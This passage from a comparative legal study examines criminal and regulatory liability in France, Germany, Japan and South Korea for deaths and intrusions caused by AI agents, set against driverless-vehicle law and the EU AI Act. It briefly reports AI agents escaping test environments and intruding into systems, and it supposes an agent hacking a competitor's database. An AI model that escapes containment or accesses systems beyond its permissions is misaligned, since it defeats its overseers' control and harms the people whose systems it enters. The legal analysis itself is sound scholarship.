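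The exemption is little help to a company whose own representative committed the offence. The Constitutional Court treats that person's act as the company's act, so there is no one else the company should have supervised.

These provisions may not apply to an AI agent's acts, because they list categories of people. The Japanese and Korean words translated as "agent" in these lists mean someone with legal authority to act for another, not software. A judge who counted a program as an "other worker" would probably break the rule against analogy. Prosecutors therefore have to find a person who violated the statute, for example by leaving an agent in control of a machine without the safeguards the law requires.

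South Korean prosecutors do not have to convict an employee before the employer can be punished. In 1987 the country's Supreme Court held that the employer's punishment does not depend on the employee's guilt, because the employer is punished for its own failure to supervise. This may help prosecutors if the employee has died or has a personal excuse, but it helps much less if every employee followed the rules and only the agent did something prohibited.

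Whether a company can be punished also depends on which statute applies. South Korea's Network Act has a joint penalty provision, so if the retailer's sales director knowingly let an agent enter a competitor's database, a court could fine the retailer up to ₩50 million. Japan's Unauthorized Access Act has no such provision, so a Japanese court could punish only the director. Where companies are liable, the maximum fines vary widely. Japan's financial markets law allows fines of up to ¥700 million for serious offences such as market manipulation, but a company that fails to take required workplace safety measures faces a fine of at most ¥500,000 under the Industrial Safety and Health Act.

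### Regulatory fines in Germany

German authorities can fine a company under section 30 of the *Regulatory Offences Act* if a person in a leading position committed a criminal or regulatory offence that breached one of the company's duties, or that enriched the company or was meant to. Directors, authorised officers and others with senior supervisory powers hold leading positions. Negligent killing is enough if it breaches the company's duty to protect its workers or customers.

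If the offender was more junior, the authorities can use section 130, which makes it a regulatory offence for a business owner to fail, intentionally or carelessly, to provide the supervision needed to prevent breaches of the business's duties. The section applies only if someone then commits a punishable breach that proper supervision would have prevented or made much harder. In a company, the directors have this duty to supervise. A director's failure to supervise is an offence by a person in a leading position, so it can lead to a fine on the company under section 30.

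Since 2013, the ceiling has been €10 million for intentional offences and €5 million for negligent ones. It limits only the punitive part of the fine. The authorities should also take away whatever the company gained from the offence, even if this takes the fine above the ceiling. In June 2018, prosecutors in Braunschweig fined Volkswagen €1 billion over software that hid the real emissions of its diesel cars during tests. They based the fine on a negligent failure to supervise, so only €5 million of it was punishment, and the other €995 million removed the company's gain. A company whose trading agent made large profits through manipulation could also face a fine consisting mostly of recovered gains, provided that the authorities could prove an offence by a human. At the chemical plant, the gain might be only a few months' savings on electricity.

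Prosecutors do not have to seek such a fine. A 2020 bill would have required them to investigate companies and raised the maximum fine for large companies to 10% of annual turnover, or 5% for negligent offences. It would also have reduced the sanction for companies that investigated themselves properly and cooperated. Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, attributes the bill's failure in 2021 to disagreement within the governing coalition.

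The government returned to corporate fines in April 2026 with a bill that implements an EU directive on environmental crime. Its changes to section 30 would apply to all companies and all offences, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Tighter environmental laws increase general business risks* (2026). The bill would quadruple the maximum fines to €40 million and €20 million and, for the first time, set out in law the criteria for deciding a fine, according to Mondaq's *Germany set to quadruple maximum corporate fines and codify statutory sentencing criteria* (2026). The Bundestag held its first reading on 11 June and referred the bill to its committees, as Pohlmann & Company's *Effectiveness becomes law* (2026) reports. In a statement to the Bundestag, Rettenmaier (2026) raised constitutional and policy objections, including to the higher maximum fines.

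A higher maximum fine would not help when an AI agent causes harm without any human committing an offence. If a salesperson hacks a competitor and the directors carelessly fail to prevent it, section 130 applies and the company can be fined. If the company's AI agent does the same and nobody intended it, nobody has committed an offence under section 202a of the Criminal Code. Without an underlying offence, section 130 does not apply, however badly the directors supervised the agent. Weigend warns that companies might be tempted to replace employees with robots to escape liability, and German law already gives them some reason to do so for offences that require intent.

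| Country | Whose offence | What connects it to the company | Maximum fine for a death through negligence | Maximum fine for intentional unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | An organ or representative | The offence was on the company's behalf | €225,000, or €375,000 for a manifestly deliberate breach of a specific safety duty | €500,000, or €750,000 if data were altered |
| Germany | A person in a leading position, including a director who failed to supervise | It breached the company's duty, or enriched or was meant to enrich the company | €5 million plus the company's gain | €10 million plus the company's gain |
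| Japan | A representative, agent or worker | A joint penalty provision and a presumed failure to take care | None under the Penal Code, ¥500,000 under the workplace safety statute | None |
| South Korea | A representative, agent or worker | A joint penalty provision and neglected supervision | None under the Criminal Act, ₩1 billion or ₩5 billion under workplace safety statutes | ₩50 million |

### What if no individual is at fault?

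Prosecutors often cannot find out who was careless, but the four legal systems handle this fairly well. German authorities can fine a company without proceedings against any individual, and they do not need to identify the offender if it is clear that someone in a leading position committed the offence. Japan, South Korea and France also do not require an individual to be convicted first.

Punishing a company is harder when many people made small misjudgements, none serious enough to count as negligence. Suppose the engineers who built the plant's agent assumed that every room had a motion sensor, the installers assumed that the supervisor would check the rooms, and the safety manager assumed that the developer had tested the agent in rooms like these. Each assumption might be reasonable on its own, and German law does not add them together. A French court might blame the head of the business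 for not making anyone responsible for the whole arrangement, as in the textile case.

Swiss law addresses part of this problem. Under Article 102 of the Swiss Criminal Code, a company is liable for an offence committed in the course of its business if nobody can attribute the offence to a particular person because the company was badly organised. The fine can reach five million francs. But the company is still liable only if a human committed an offence, which is not certain when an AI agent made the harmful decision.

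Weigend, who uses "robot" for any AI device, considers treating a robot's harmful act as the company's own. If the law regarded the robot as a tool, prosecutors would still need to find an employee who had used it carelessly, and often they could not. Treating robots like employees would give the company a strong reason to design, program and monitor them well.

Whether it is fair to punish a company for harm caused by its AI agent depends on why companies are liable. One theory regards certain managers as the company's other self, so their guilt is also the company's. French law and section 30 largely follow this theory. It cannot justify liability for harm caused by robots, because a robot has no guilt that could pass to the company. Under the other theory, a company is guilty because it was badly organised. Weigend thinks this can justify liability for robots. A company is badly organised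 if it does not make sure that its AI systems work properly, or if it uses one without being able to predict that it will act safely. If the system learns by itself, nobody is better placed than the company to limit and supervise the learning. Weigend compares this to the responsibility of a dog's owner, at least where the robot had a recognisable tendency to cause harm.

Under the special rules Weigend proposes, a company could be punished only if it had control over the robot and benefited from its work. Control can mean the power to design the robot, modify it, override its decisions or switch it off. The prosecution would also have to prove that the company was at least negligent and could have avoided the harm with proper diligence. The rules would need their own statute and would apply only if nobody could trace the malfunction to a particular human source.

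Some objections to the proposal apply to all corporate punishment. A company has no conscience and cannot feel guilt, so it is odd to blame it morally. The fine also falls on shareholders, creditors and employees who did nothing wrong. Weigend largely concedes the theoretical problems and regards company liability as a pragmatic way to prevent crime. The objection about shareholders is not very strong, since they also receive the profits from cutting corners. The objection about blame is a reason to prefer a regulatory fine like Germany's, which expresses less moral condemnation than a homicide conviction.

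Another objection is that the threat of punishment could discourage companies from using beneficial technology, and that compulsory insurance might be enough. Weigend takes this seriously and therefore rejects strict liability. Sachoulidou's objection to punishing people merely to have a culprit has less force here, because fining a company does not treat a human being as an object. But in 1966 the Federal Constitutional Court held that, under the German constitution, even a company may be punished only for fault, and that only the fault of the people who act responsibly for it counts. A German statute based purely on bad organisation would have to overcome that judgment.

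Weigend's proposal requires at least negligence by the company's human agents, but Weigend also wants its special rules to apply when nobody can trace the harm to a human. These conditions are compatible only if prosecutors are allowed to prove that the company's precautions were inadequate without proving who was responsible for them. The proposal would then help when several small failings add up to a serious one. It would not cover a careful company whose AI agent killed someone anyway, which seems right if the remaining danger was a permitted risk.

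It would also be difficult to say when a company is negligent. If a company counts as badly organised because it cannot fully predict what its system will do, then every company that uses a learning system is badly organised, and the negligence dilemma returns for companies instead of individuals. A statute would have to specify the precautions that companies must take, such as testing the agent for each new task, restricting its permissions and reviewing its mistakes. A company that neglected them would have little reason to call its punishment unfair. Weigend's proposal is a sensible way to fill the gap if such rules are in place, but otherwise it leaves too much for judges to decide after an accident.

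Legislators would also have to decide which company to punish. Weigend lists the firms that might be responsible for an automated car, from the designer to the owner, but does not choose between them. In the plant case, the developer earned a licence fee and could change the software, while the chemical company saved energy and could switch the agent off. Both benefited and had control, so a court would have to compare what each could have done to prevent the death.

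### What the companies in the plant case would pay

The chemical company would very probably be guilty of involuntary homicide in France. If the safety manager had a valid delegation, the manager was the company's representative, and the unworkable approval procedure was at least ordinary carelessness. If the delegation was invalid, responsibility stayed with the head of the business, who had failed to organise proper supervision. The company could not avoid conviction by blaming the supervisor for approving the request, because the appeal court rejected that kind of argument in the AF447 case. The fine could reach €225,000. The developer could also be convicted if one of its organs or representatives had approved the release after tests with too few night shifts, and better tests would certainly have prevented the death.

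In Germany, the outcome depends partly on the safety manager's rank. If the manager had senior supervisory powers, negligent killing by the manager would be enough for a fine under section 30. If not, prosecutors would have to show that a director had failed to supervise the manager, for instance by never asking how one person could check 300 requests in a shift. The company could then pay up to €5 million, or up to €20 million if the higher ceiling was already in force when the worker died, plus the money it had saved on energy. If the manager was too junior for section 30 and had lied convincingly when the directors asked, the company should not pay. The developer could face a fine if someone in a leading position had approved the release without adequate tests.

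A Korean court could fine the chemical company up to ₩5 billion if the chief executive was found guilty under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act. If the chief executive was acquitted, the company might still be fined up to ₩1 billion under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Prosecutors would then have to show that someone responsible for safety knowingly left out a required measure against lack of oxygen, that this led to the death, and that the company neglected its supervision. The developer, which did not control the workplace, would probably not be fined.

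Japan would punish the chemical company least. The country's workplace safety statute requires employers to take the necessary measures for ventilation, and a joint penalty provision covers breaches of that duty. But the statute does not expressly punish negligence for such a breach, so the prosecution would have to prove that a manager or employee knew, or at least accepted, that the required measures were missing. The safety manager probably knew that the supervisor could not check every request, but may still have believed that the agent cut off the air only to empty rooms. If the court accepted that, the company would not be fined. Otherwise it would pay at most ¥500,000, while the safety manager could go to prison for up to five years for professional negligence. The developer did not employ the worker, so it would not be liable under this provision.

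## Who answers when an automated vehicle kills someone?

In the plant case, courts would have to apply laws that parliaments wrote with human employees in mind. For road traffic, legislators have specified when a driver, manufacturer or operator is responsible for what an automated vehicle does. No other field of law divides criminal responsibility between people and a system in such detail.

The rules depend on how much of the driving the vehicle does. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, describes the six levels in international use. At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed and a Level 2 system helps with both, but the driver must always watch the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away but has to take over when the system signals, usually with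 a few seconds' notice. A Level 4 vehicle can bring itself to a safe stop, so no human has to be ready to take over, but it can drive itself only in certain places or conditions. A Level 5 vehicle could drive itself wherever a competent human could.

### Two fatal accidents with driver assistance

In 2012 a driver near Aschaffenburg in Bavaria had a stroke and lost consciousness at the wheel. The car would probably have left the road and stopped before the next village, but its lane-keeping system steered it back. It entered the village at high speed and killed a young woman and her child. Eric Hilgendorf, a criminal law professor in Würzburg, made the accident well known among German lawyers.

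Nothing the driver did while unconscious was conduct in the legal sense, so he could be guilty only if he had set out despite warning signs. The manufacturer's staff could perhaps have foreseen the accident, because drivers occasionally collapse. But lane-keeping systems also prevent accidents, and the usual view is that this danger was a permitted risk. A court might be stricter today, since some cars can now detect an unresponsive driver and stop themselves. Permitted risk covers only the danger that remains after reasonable precautions, so a manufacturer that left out this function would need a good reason.

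The other accident happened on a motorway near Yokohama on 29 April 2018 and involved a Tesla with a Level 2 system. The driver became too sleepy to watch the road properly but kept driving for about four minutes, then fell asleep. When the slow car ahead of the Tesla changed lanes, the system did not detect several vehicles stopped in the road and accelerated from about 13 to 38 km/h. The Tesla hit a parked motorcycle and the people next to it, killing one and injuring two.

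The Yokohama District Court convicted the driver in March 2020. Hihara sets out its reasoning in detail. The driver may have believed that the car would stop for obstacles, but had been told that preventing accidents was basically the driver's responsibility, and knew that the system might not always react properly. The court held that the driver should have stopped as soon as the sleepiness became severe, since there were several emergency lay-bys. An alert driver would also have noticed the car accelerating strangely, and could have avoided the crash by braking 19 metres before the motorcycle.

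The defence argued that drivers who trust such a system notice danger later than others, because they notice it only when the system behaves unusually. The court rejected this. Hihara accepts that falling asleep was negligent, but thinks the court should not have ignored the difference between a Level 2 car and an ordinary one. The court also disregarded the system's failure when it set the sentence. The argument about trust would be much stronger for a driver who was awake, had watched the car stop correctly hundreds of times and braked a second too late.

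### France: the manufacturer answers for fault

Under Article L121-1 of the French Highway Code, drivers are criminally liable for the offences they commit while driving (Legifrance, *Code de la route*, 2022). An ordinance of April 2021 added an exception in Article L123-1, under which the driver is not liable for an offence that results from the vehicle's manoeuvres while an automated system has "dynamic control", meaning that it steers, controls the speed, monitors the road and reacts to traffic. The exception applies only if the driver switched the system on after it indicated that it could drive in the conditions at the time.

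The exemption ends when the driver takes control, or when the transition period after the system's takeover request runs out. It also does not protect a driver who disobeys the police or fails to make way for an ambulance. The driver must stay fit and ready to take over, but the article does not make the exemption conditional on that duty. So a driver who is asleep when the system hits a pedestrian has broken the duty but seems to keep the exemption, provided the system had not asked the driver to take over.

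Article L123-2 makes the manufacturer liable for involuntary killing or injury while the system has control. The prosecution must still prove fault under Article 121-3 of the Penal Code, though for a company ordinary carelessness is enough. The manufacturer must also pay the fines for minor traffic offences, according to the Automobile Club's *Véhicules autonomes un pas dans la mobilité de demain*.

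These rules work only if somebody can establish whether the person or the system was driving at the time. According to the Ministère de l’Écologie's *Ordonnance n° 2021-443 du 14 avril 2021* (2021), an official summary, the police can therefore obtain data on whether the system was switched on, and a driver who contests a fine can submit proof that it was. The ordinance also covers automated transport services such as driverless shuttles. Their designers must define the conditions of use, and only an authorised person with the right driving licence may intervene remotely.

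In July 2025, France created the offence of road homicide and changed the penalties (Assemblée nationale et Sénat, *Loi no 2025-622 du 9 juillet 2025 créant l’homicide routier*, 2025). A driver who kills someone through ordinary carelessness still faces up to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine. The maximum rises to seven years and €100,000 if one of ten circumstances applies, such as drunkenness, driving without a licence or exceeding the speed limit by at least 30 km/h. If two or more apply, the maximum is ten years and €150,000.

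The same law added road homicide to the offences for which a manufacturer can be liable under Article L123-2. A company can therefore be fined up to €500,000, or €750,000 in the most serious cases, which is five times the maximum for an individual. This will rarely matter, because the offence depends on circumstances such as drunk driving or a lost licence, which do not apply to software. Exceeding the speed limit by 30 km/h also counts, and software can do that, but the law refers to speeding by "the driver", and the manufacturer could argue that there was no driver. That argument might succeed, because French judges must interpret criminal statutes strictly.

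### Germany: the driver, the keeper and the technical supervisor

In Germany, a person who switches on a Level 3 system is still the driver while the system steers, under section 1a of the Road Traffic Act. Section 1b, in force since 2017, allows the driver to look away from the road but requires them to stay alert enough to take over. They must take over immediately if the system asks, or if it is obvious that the system can no longer be used as intended. A driver who reads a newspaper is therefore not negligent just for that, but one who ignores a request to take over and kills someone can be guilty of negligent killing under section 222 of the Criminal Code.

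These rules now matter less than legislators expected, at least for new cars. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering their Level 3 systems because the systems were expensive and few customers wanted them.

Since 2021, sections 1d to 1l have allowed Level 4 vehicles to drive without a driver in approved areas. A "technical supervisor", who must be a human being, can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres from outside. Section 1f lists this person's duties:

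- assess a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, and approve it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre is safe;
- switch off the automated driving immediately when the vehicle signals that this is necessary;
- assess the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any necessary safety measures;
- contact the passengers immediately if the vehicle has brought itself to a safe stop, and take the measures needed to protect traffic.

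Nearly all of these duties arise when the vehicle sends a signal. The supervisor does not have to watch the road continuously, because the vehicle must be able to drive without constant supervision and stop by itself when it reaches its limits. It also must not carry out a manoeuvre the supervisor orders if doing so would endanger people. If the supervisor ignores a warning about a failing sensor and somebody dies as a result, a conviction under section 222 is possible. If the vehicle misclassifies a child as a shadow and sends no signal, the supervisor has done nothing wrong, and prosecutors must look at the manufacturer's staff and the keeper.

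The keeper, who is responsible for operating the vehicle, must maintain it and ensure that someone carries out the supervisor's duties. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, observe that the law places most duties on keepers and that a private person could hardly fulfil them. In its bill to the Bundestag, the government assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of such vehicles for the foreseeable future. The keeper will usually be a transport company, and the general rules on negligence and regulatory fines will apply to its managers.

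These sections define what each person must do, but none creates a special homicide offence, and prosecutors still have to prove negligence and causation. The definitions help considerably because a court does not have to invent the duties after an accident.

An ordinance of July 2025 allows people to drive vehicles remotely. A remote driver steers the vehicle, so a court would judge that person's mistakes much like those of a driver in the car. In March 2026 the Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) replaced the term "highly or fully automated" driving with "automated" driving. The new term matches international usage and does not change who is responsible. The Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents the German states, approved the Act in May.

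### Japan: a licensed operator with named staff

Japan also treats the user of a Level 3 system as the driver. If the driver carelessly kills someone, the charge is negligent driving causing death or injury, which carries up to seven years in prison. The driver may use a phone or look at a screen while the system drives, but must be able to take over immediately. Hihara points out that the exemption for phones and screens does not mention books, so a driver who reads one may still be breaking the general duty to drive safely. He recommends that the law directly state the duty to take over, then list the exceptions.

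Since April 2023, Japan has licensed driverless Level 4 services. The operator needs a permit, must follow an approved plan and must appoint a supervisor, who can work on board or from a control room. The supervisor checks that the system is working and must end the journey if it is not. Other named staff go to the scene after an accident.

Under the Road Traffic Act, these people are not driving. If their carelessness kills someone, prosecutors cannot charge them with negligent driving and must instead use professional negligence under Article 211 of the Penal Code, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. Breaching the supervisor's duties is not an offence in itself, but Hihara thinks courts can use those duties to decide what care was necessary.

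The law is stricter about what happens after an accident. Failing to take the required measures after someone is hurt or killed carries up to five years in prison or a fine of ¥1 million, and a court can also fine the company under a joint penalty provision. A Japanese operator can therefore be fined if its staff fail to take those measures after a fatal crash, but it cannot be fined for the negligence that caused the crash.

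### South Korea: using the system counts as driving

South Korea's Road Traffic Act defines driving to include using an automated driving system. If the system prompts the driver to take over, the driver must do so without delay. Under a special statute on traffic accidents, a driver whose negligence kills someone faces up to five years in prison or a fine of up to ₩20 million, the same maximum as for occupational negligence.

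This works well for Level 3 but less well for a driverless taxi, where the person "using" the system could be the passenger who ordered it, an employee in a control room or nobody. A passenger who only chose a destination could hardly be negligent, so prosecutors would probably charge the employee or the operator's managers with occupational negligence under Article 268 of the Criminal Act.

That could put the employee in a worse position than a driver. The special statute normally prevents the prosecution of a fully insured driver who injures someone, unless the driver committed a serious traffic violation or the injuries are very grave. A control-room employee who does not count as a driver lacks this protection and could be prosecuted for causing the same injury.

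South Korea has no equivalent of France's Article L123-2, but a car is clearly a product under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act. If a design defect kills a pedestrian, the manufacturer's top manager could go to prison for failing to maintain a proper safety system. Unlike the French provision, this rule applies to an individual. Since March 2025, South Korea has also had a procedure for certifying Level 4 vehicles for which there are no general safety standards yet. The certificate could help a manager show that the company took the danger seriously, but it would not excuse ignoring later accidents.

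| Country | If a human must be ready to take over | If there is no driver |
|---|---|---|
| France | The manufacturer if at fault; the driver after failing to take over in time | The manufacturer if at fault; remote staff and managers under the ordinary rules on involuntary homicide |
| Germany | The driver for negligent killing, up to 5 years | The technical supervisor, or responsible people at the keeper or manufacturer, for negligent killing, up to 5 years |
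| Japan | The driver for negligent driving, up to 7 years | The operator's supervisor, staff or managers for professional negligence, up to 5 years |
| South Korea | The driver, up to 5 years | Staff or managers for occupational negligence, up to 5 years; the manufacturer's top manager if a defect kills someone |

In all four countries, the manufacturer's engineers and managers can also be guilty of negligence under the general rules.

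### Why constant attention produces scapegoats

Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, compare the French rules with proposals from Singapore and the United Kingdom. They examine how each handles "negligence failures", cases in which an AI system causes harm but no human can be held responsible under the usual elements of negligence. The causes include a lack of real control over the system, only vague foresight of the harm, and the division of responsibility among many people.

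Giannini and Kwik reject the idea of requiring a human to watch the system at all times and punishing that person if anything goes wrong, because people are bad at passive monitoring. A person who has had nothing to do for an hour pays less attention and, when an alarm sounds, needs time to understand the situation. Pilots have become disoriented when an autopilot suddenly returned control to them. If a collision is only seconds away, the supervisor may have no real control. Convicting that person would make them a scapegoat for the system's failure, and constant monitoring would also remove much of the benefit of automation.

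Giannini and Kwik discuss the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018. The car had failed to classify her correctly, and the operator in the driver's seat had been looking at a phone. American investigators considered the operator's inattention the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of operators. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

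A similar but smaller case arose in Japan in August 2021, when an automated Toyota bus hit a visually impaired judo competitor in the athletes' village at the Tokyo Paralympics. The police referred the operator on board to prosecutors. Neither vehicle was legally driverless. When a human is on board, that person is the easiest to identify and charge.

The scapegoat argument is strongest where the human had too little time to react. It is weaker for Uber's operator, who had been told to watch the road and looked at a phone instead. Giannini and Kwik treat inattention as a human failure when the system gives proper warning and enough time to react but the human does not. They also note that people tend to trust a system that is almost always right, even when they have been warned that it makes mistakes. A company that knows this and still relies on one person's attention has made a mistake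 of its own. A court can convict both, but it should not assume that the operator's inattention settles whether the company is at fault.

The three systems in the comparison deal with this problem differently:

- In France, the exemption ends if the driver has not taken over by the end of the transition period. Giannini and Kwik think that the duty to be ready for such a request severely limits the exemption's value, because a short transition period could demand the impossible.
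- The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland proposed exempting the "user-in-charge" of an approved vehicle from offences such as careless driving. This person does not have to monitor the road but must respond to a clear request to take over. Parliament adopted much of this approach in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.
- In Singapore, a law reform committee considered AI systems in general. Its "user-in-charge" is whoever directs the system, approves its actions, oversees it or has a duty to intervene. The committee suggested that legislation could specify when this person must take over, for instance if an accident has closed the road.

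The two approaches differ when a police officer signals an automated car to stop. Under Singapore's approach, the law could require the human to notice and take over. The British proposal treats responding to the officer as part of driving, so the vehicle must do it. French law is closer to Singapore's approach because it keeps the driver liable for disobeying the police. The driver therefore has a reason to keep watching the road, even though the exemption was meant to make that unnecessary.

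Giannini and Kwik recommend that legislators test how long people need to take back control before setting the transition period. UN rules for one type of Level 3 system allow the vehicle to begin an emergency stop ten seconds after it first prompts the driver to take over, but some estimates Beck cites are much longer. Giannini and Kwik also recommend special training and a licence for users. Without these requirements, people have an incentive to learn as little as possible about the system so that they can later deny knowing about its dangers.

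### Could the same rules apply to software agents?

In Germany, a driverless car needs an operating permit and an approved operating area. Under the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the manufacturer applies for the permit by submitting a manual, a safety concept and a catalogue of test scenarios. Any later change to the vehicle needs approval. The keeper then chooses an operating area and submits criminal record certificates for the responsible people. A separate authority must approve the area, and may do so only if the vehicle does not endanger people there significantly more than ordinary local traffic does.

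Most software agents have none of this. The same agent can answer letters and control a chemical plant, so no single test can cover every use. Its developer may update it every few weeks, and anyone with a credit card may be able to start one. Agents also have few equivalents of the accident statistics that let regulators compare automated cars with human drivers. Even that comparison is difficult, because the authorities record deaths reliably but miss many minor collisions.

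The French exemption would be a poor model for the companies that deploy agents. The driver of an automated car chooses little more than the destination, while a deployer chooses the agent's goal, its permissions and who supervises it. Exempting the deployer whenever the agent was in control would protect the people who made the most important decisions, such as the safety manager in the plant case. A similar exemption would make more sense for employees like the plant's supervisor, who did not choose the agent and cannot realistically check its work. The exemption should end when the agent gives a clear warning and the employee has enough time to act on it.

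The German list of duties is easier to transfer. The law could require an agent to signal specific problems and a trained person to respond, instead of having that person approve everything. The most useful rule is that the vehicle must stop safely by itself if it reaches its limits. At the plant, the equivalent would be to leave the air on until somebody confirms that the room is empty, so a supervisor who fell behind with the requests would waste electricity rather than kill someone.

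This works only if there is a safe state. A ventilation system has one, but an agent that has cancelled a hospital's oxygen delivery does not make the patients safe by stopping. For such tasks, the law would have to require approval before any step the agent cannot easily reverse, and limit how many approvals one person may handle.

An operating area could also work for some agents. A company could specify which machines, accounts and data an agent may use and block access to everything else. For a chemical plant, an authority could check these limits before approving the agent, as it does with a bus route. This is much less practical for an agent that browses the internet, because it may open pages run by anyone. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to stay in a closed environment, so a permit would achieve little without technical barriers.

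Applied to AI agents, Japan's requirement for a licensed operator and named staff would let investigators know after an accident who was responsible for monitoring the agent and what that person was supposed to do. But naming an employee without giving them time, information and the power to stop the agent would only make them a scapegoat if something went wrong. A licence would also do little about people who run agents anonymously or from abroad. The requirement would therefore suit hospitals, power stations and factories better than ordinary office software.

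For the remaining cases, another of the Singapore committee's suggestions may be more useful. It considered a duty, modeled on workplace safety law, for whoever is closest to the system and has the resources to change it to take reasonably practicable precautions. This duty could apply without type approval or a fixed operating area. South Korea already imposes a similar duty on top managers, though the Act that imposes it probably does not cover software that runs on a remote server.

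## Do AI laws and guidelines set the standard of care in a criminal case?

Traffic law sets out fairly precisely what the technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle must do. For most other AI agents, a court deciding whether someone was careless has only more general rules, chiefly the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and Japan's guidelines for businesses. Breaching one of these is not enough to make someone guilty of negligent killing, though there are proposals to make some breaches offences in themselves.

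### How a criminal court uses outside rules

In all four countries, breaking a safety rule is evidence of carelessness, because the rule reflects what legislators or experts considered necessary. The prosecution must still prove that the harm was foreseeable and that following the rule would have prevented it. German courts also ask what the rule is for. In an old Imperial Court case, two cyclists were riding one behind the other at night without lights, and the first collided with an oncoming cyclist. A light on the second bicycle might have prevented this. But the court did not hold the second rider responsible, because the rule requiring lights is meant to prevent a cyclist's own collisions, not other people's. Similarly, a developer that fails to register its agent in an EU database may have broken a rule, but the purpose of that rule is not to prevent a worker's death.

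Following the rules is evidence of care. The law had not required automatic braking on curves, which helped the former presidents of JR West. But a Paris court convicted Airbus over the AF447 crash even though regulators had certified the A330. One important difference is that Airbus had already received reports of similar failures. Legislators write rules for typical cases, so someone who learns of an unusual danger may have to do more than the rules require.

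### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places its most detailed safety duties on the providers (roughly, the developers) and deployers of "high-risk" systems:

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and test it (Art. 9) | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, and stop using it if it may be dangerous (Art. 26) |
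| Logs | Make the system record events automatically and keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Arts. 12 and 19) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Art. 26) |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override it and stop it (Art. 14) | Appoint people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Art. 26) |

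Many of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The law firm Cooley explains that this exemption extends to further units of the same type and model. Developers update agents often, so disputes will arise over how large an update must be to end the exemption.

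A court may still treat a postponed duty as evidence of what careful companies do. The EU delayed the duties largely because the technical standards were late, not because it thought the precautions unnecessary. Only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. The defence can fairly reply that the legislature allowed companies to wait, so a missing risk management file does not prove carelessness. That reply is much weaker when the missing precaution is a simple one that requires no European standard, such as looking into a room.

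The plant's agent may not count as high-risk, even though it can kill someone. The Act's list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in chemical plants generally. A system can also be high-risk as a safety component of certain regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU has narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude systems used only for purposes such as optimising performance. The developer might therefore argue that it sold an energy-saving tool, but this argument should fail because the definition still includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

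But the agent must also be connected to one of the regulated products. The most likely product is machinery, and the EU has just replaced most of the Act's high-risk duties for machinery with separate rules for that sector. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, says manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

One duty already applies to the chemical company. Every deployer must take measures to support its staff's "AI literacy", taking into account their training and how they use the system. A company that did not train its supervisor on the agent's typical mistakes would probably breach this duty, although training would not give the supervisor more time.

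Breaching the high-risk duties can lead to an administrative fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. For a company with Airbus's 2024 revenue, 3% would be about €2.1 billion, more than 9,000 times the ordinary French maximum fine for involuntary homicide. Large companies may therefore fear the regulator more than the criminal court, although the regulator cannot imprison managers.

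### Does the Act contain a "specific safety duty"?

The question matters in France because a manifestly deliberate breach of a precise legal duty is one form of qualified fault. The AI Act probably qualifies as a source of such duties because EU regulations apply directly in France, but few of its duties are precise enough to leave no room for judgement.

The duty to keep logs for six months is precise, but deleting a log does not expose anyone to a risk of death. The duties to reduce risks and appoint competent supervisors do concern safety, but they require judgement. The deployer's duty to follow the provider's instructions is the best candidate. If the instructions forbid the plant from cutting off the air before someone has looked into the room, the manager knows exactly what to do. But a private company wrote that instruction, so French judges would probably not treat it as a duty imposed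 by law.

A breach of the Act could still help prove a serious fault. A manager who had read the instruction and ignored it could hardly claim ignorance of the risk.

### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents. Providers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026.

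In October 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the intrusions by their agents, including whether any organisations in the EU were affected. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

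It is doubtful whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still amount to a failure to assess the risks of internal research, but that lawyers dispute this. The companies could also object that the known intrusions happened before the Commission had the power to fine them.

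Even a formal finding against either company would do little to support a prosecution for unauthorised access. It might show that the company assessed the risks badly, but the offence requires intention. The finding would be more useful if an agent had injured someone, because a prosecutor could then use it as evidence of negligence. The court would still have to decide which person was negligent.

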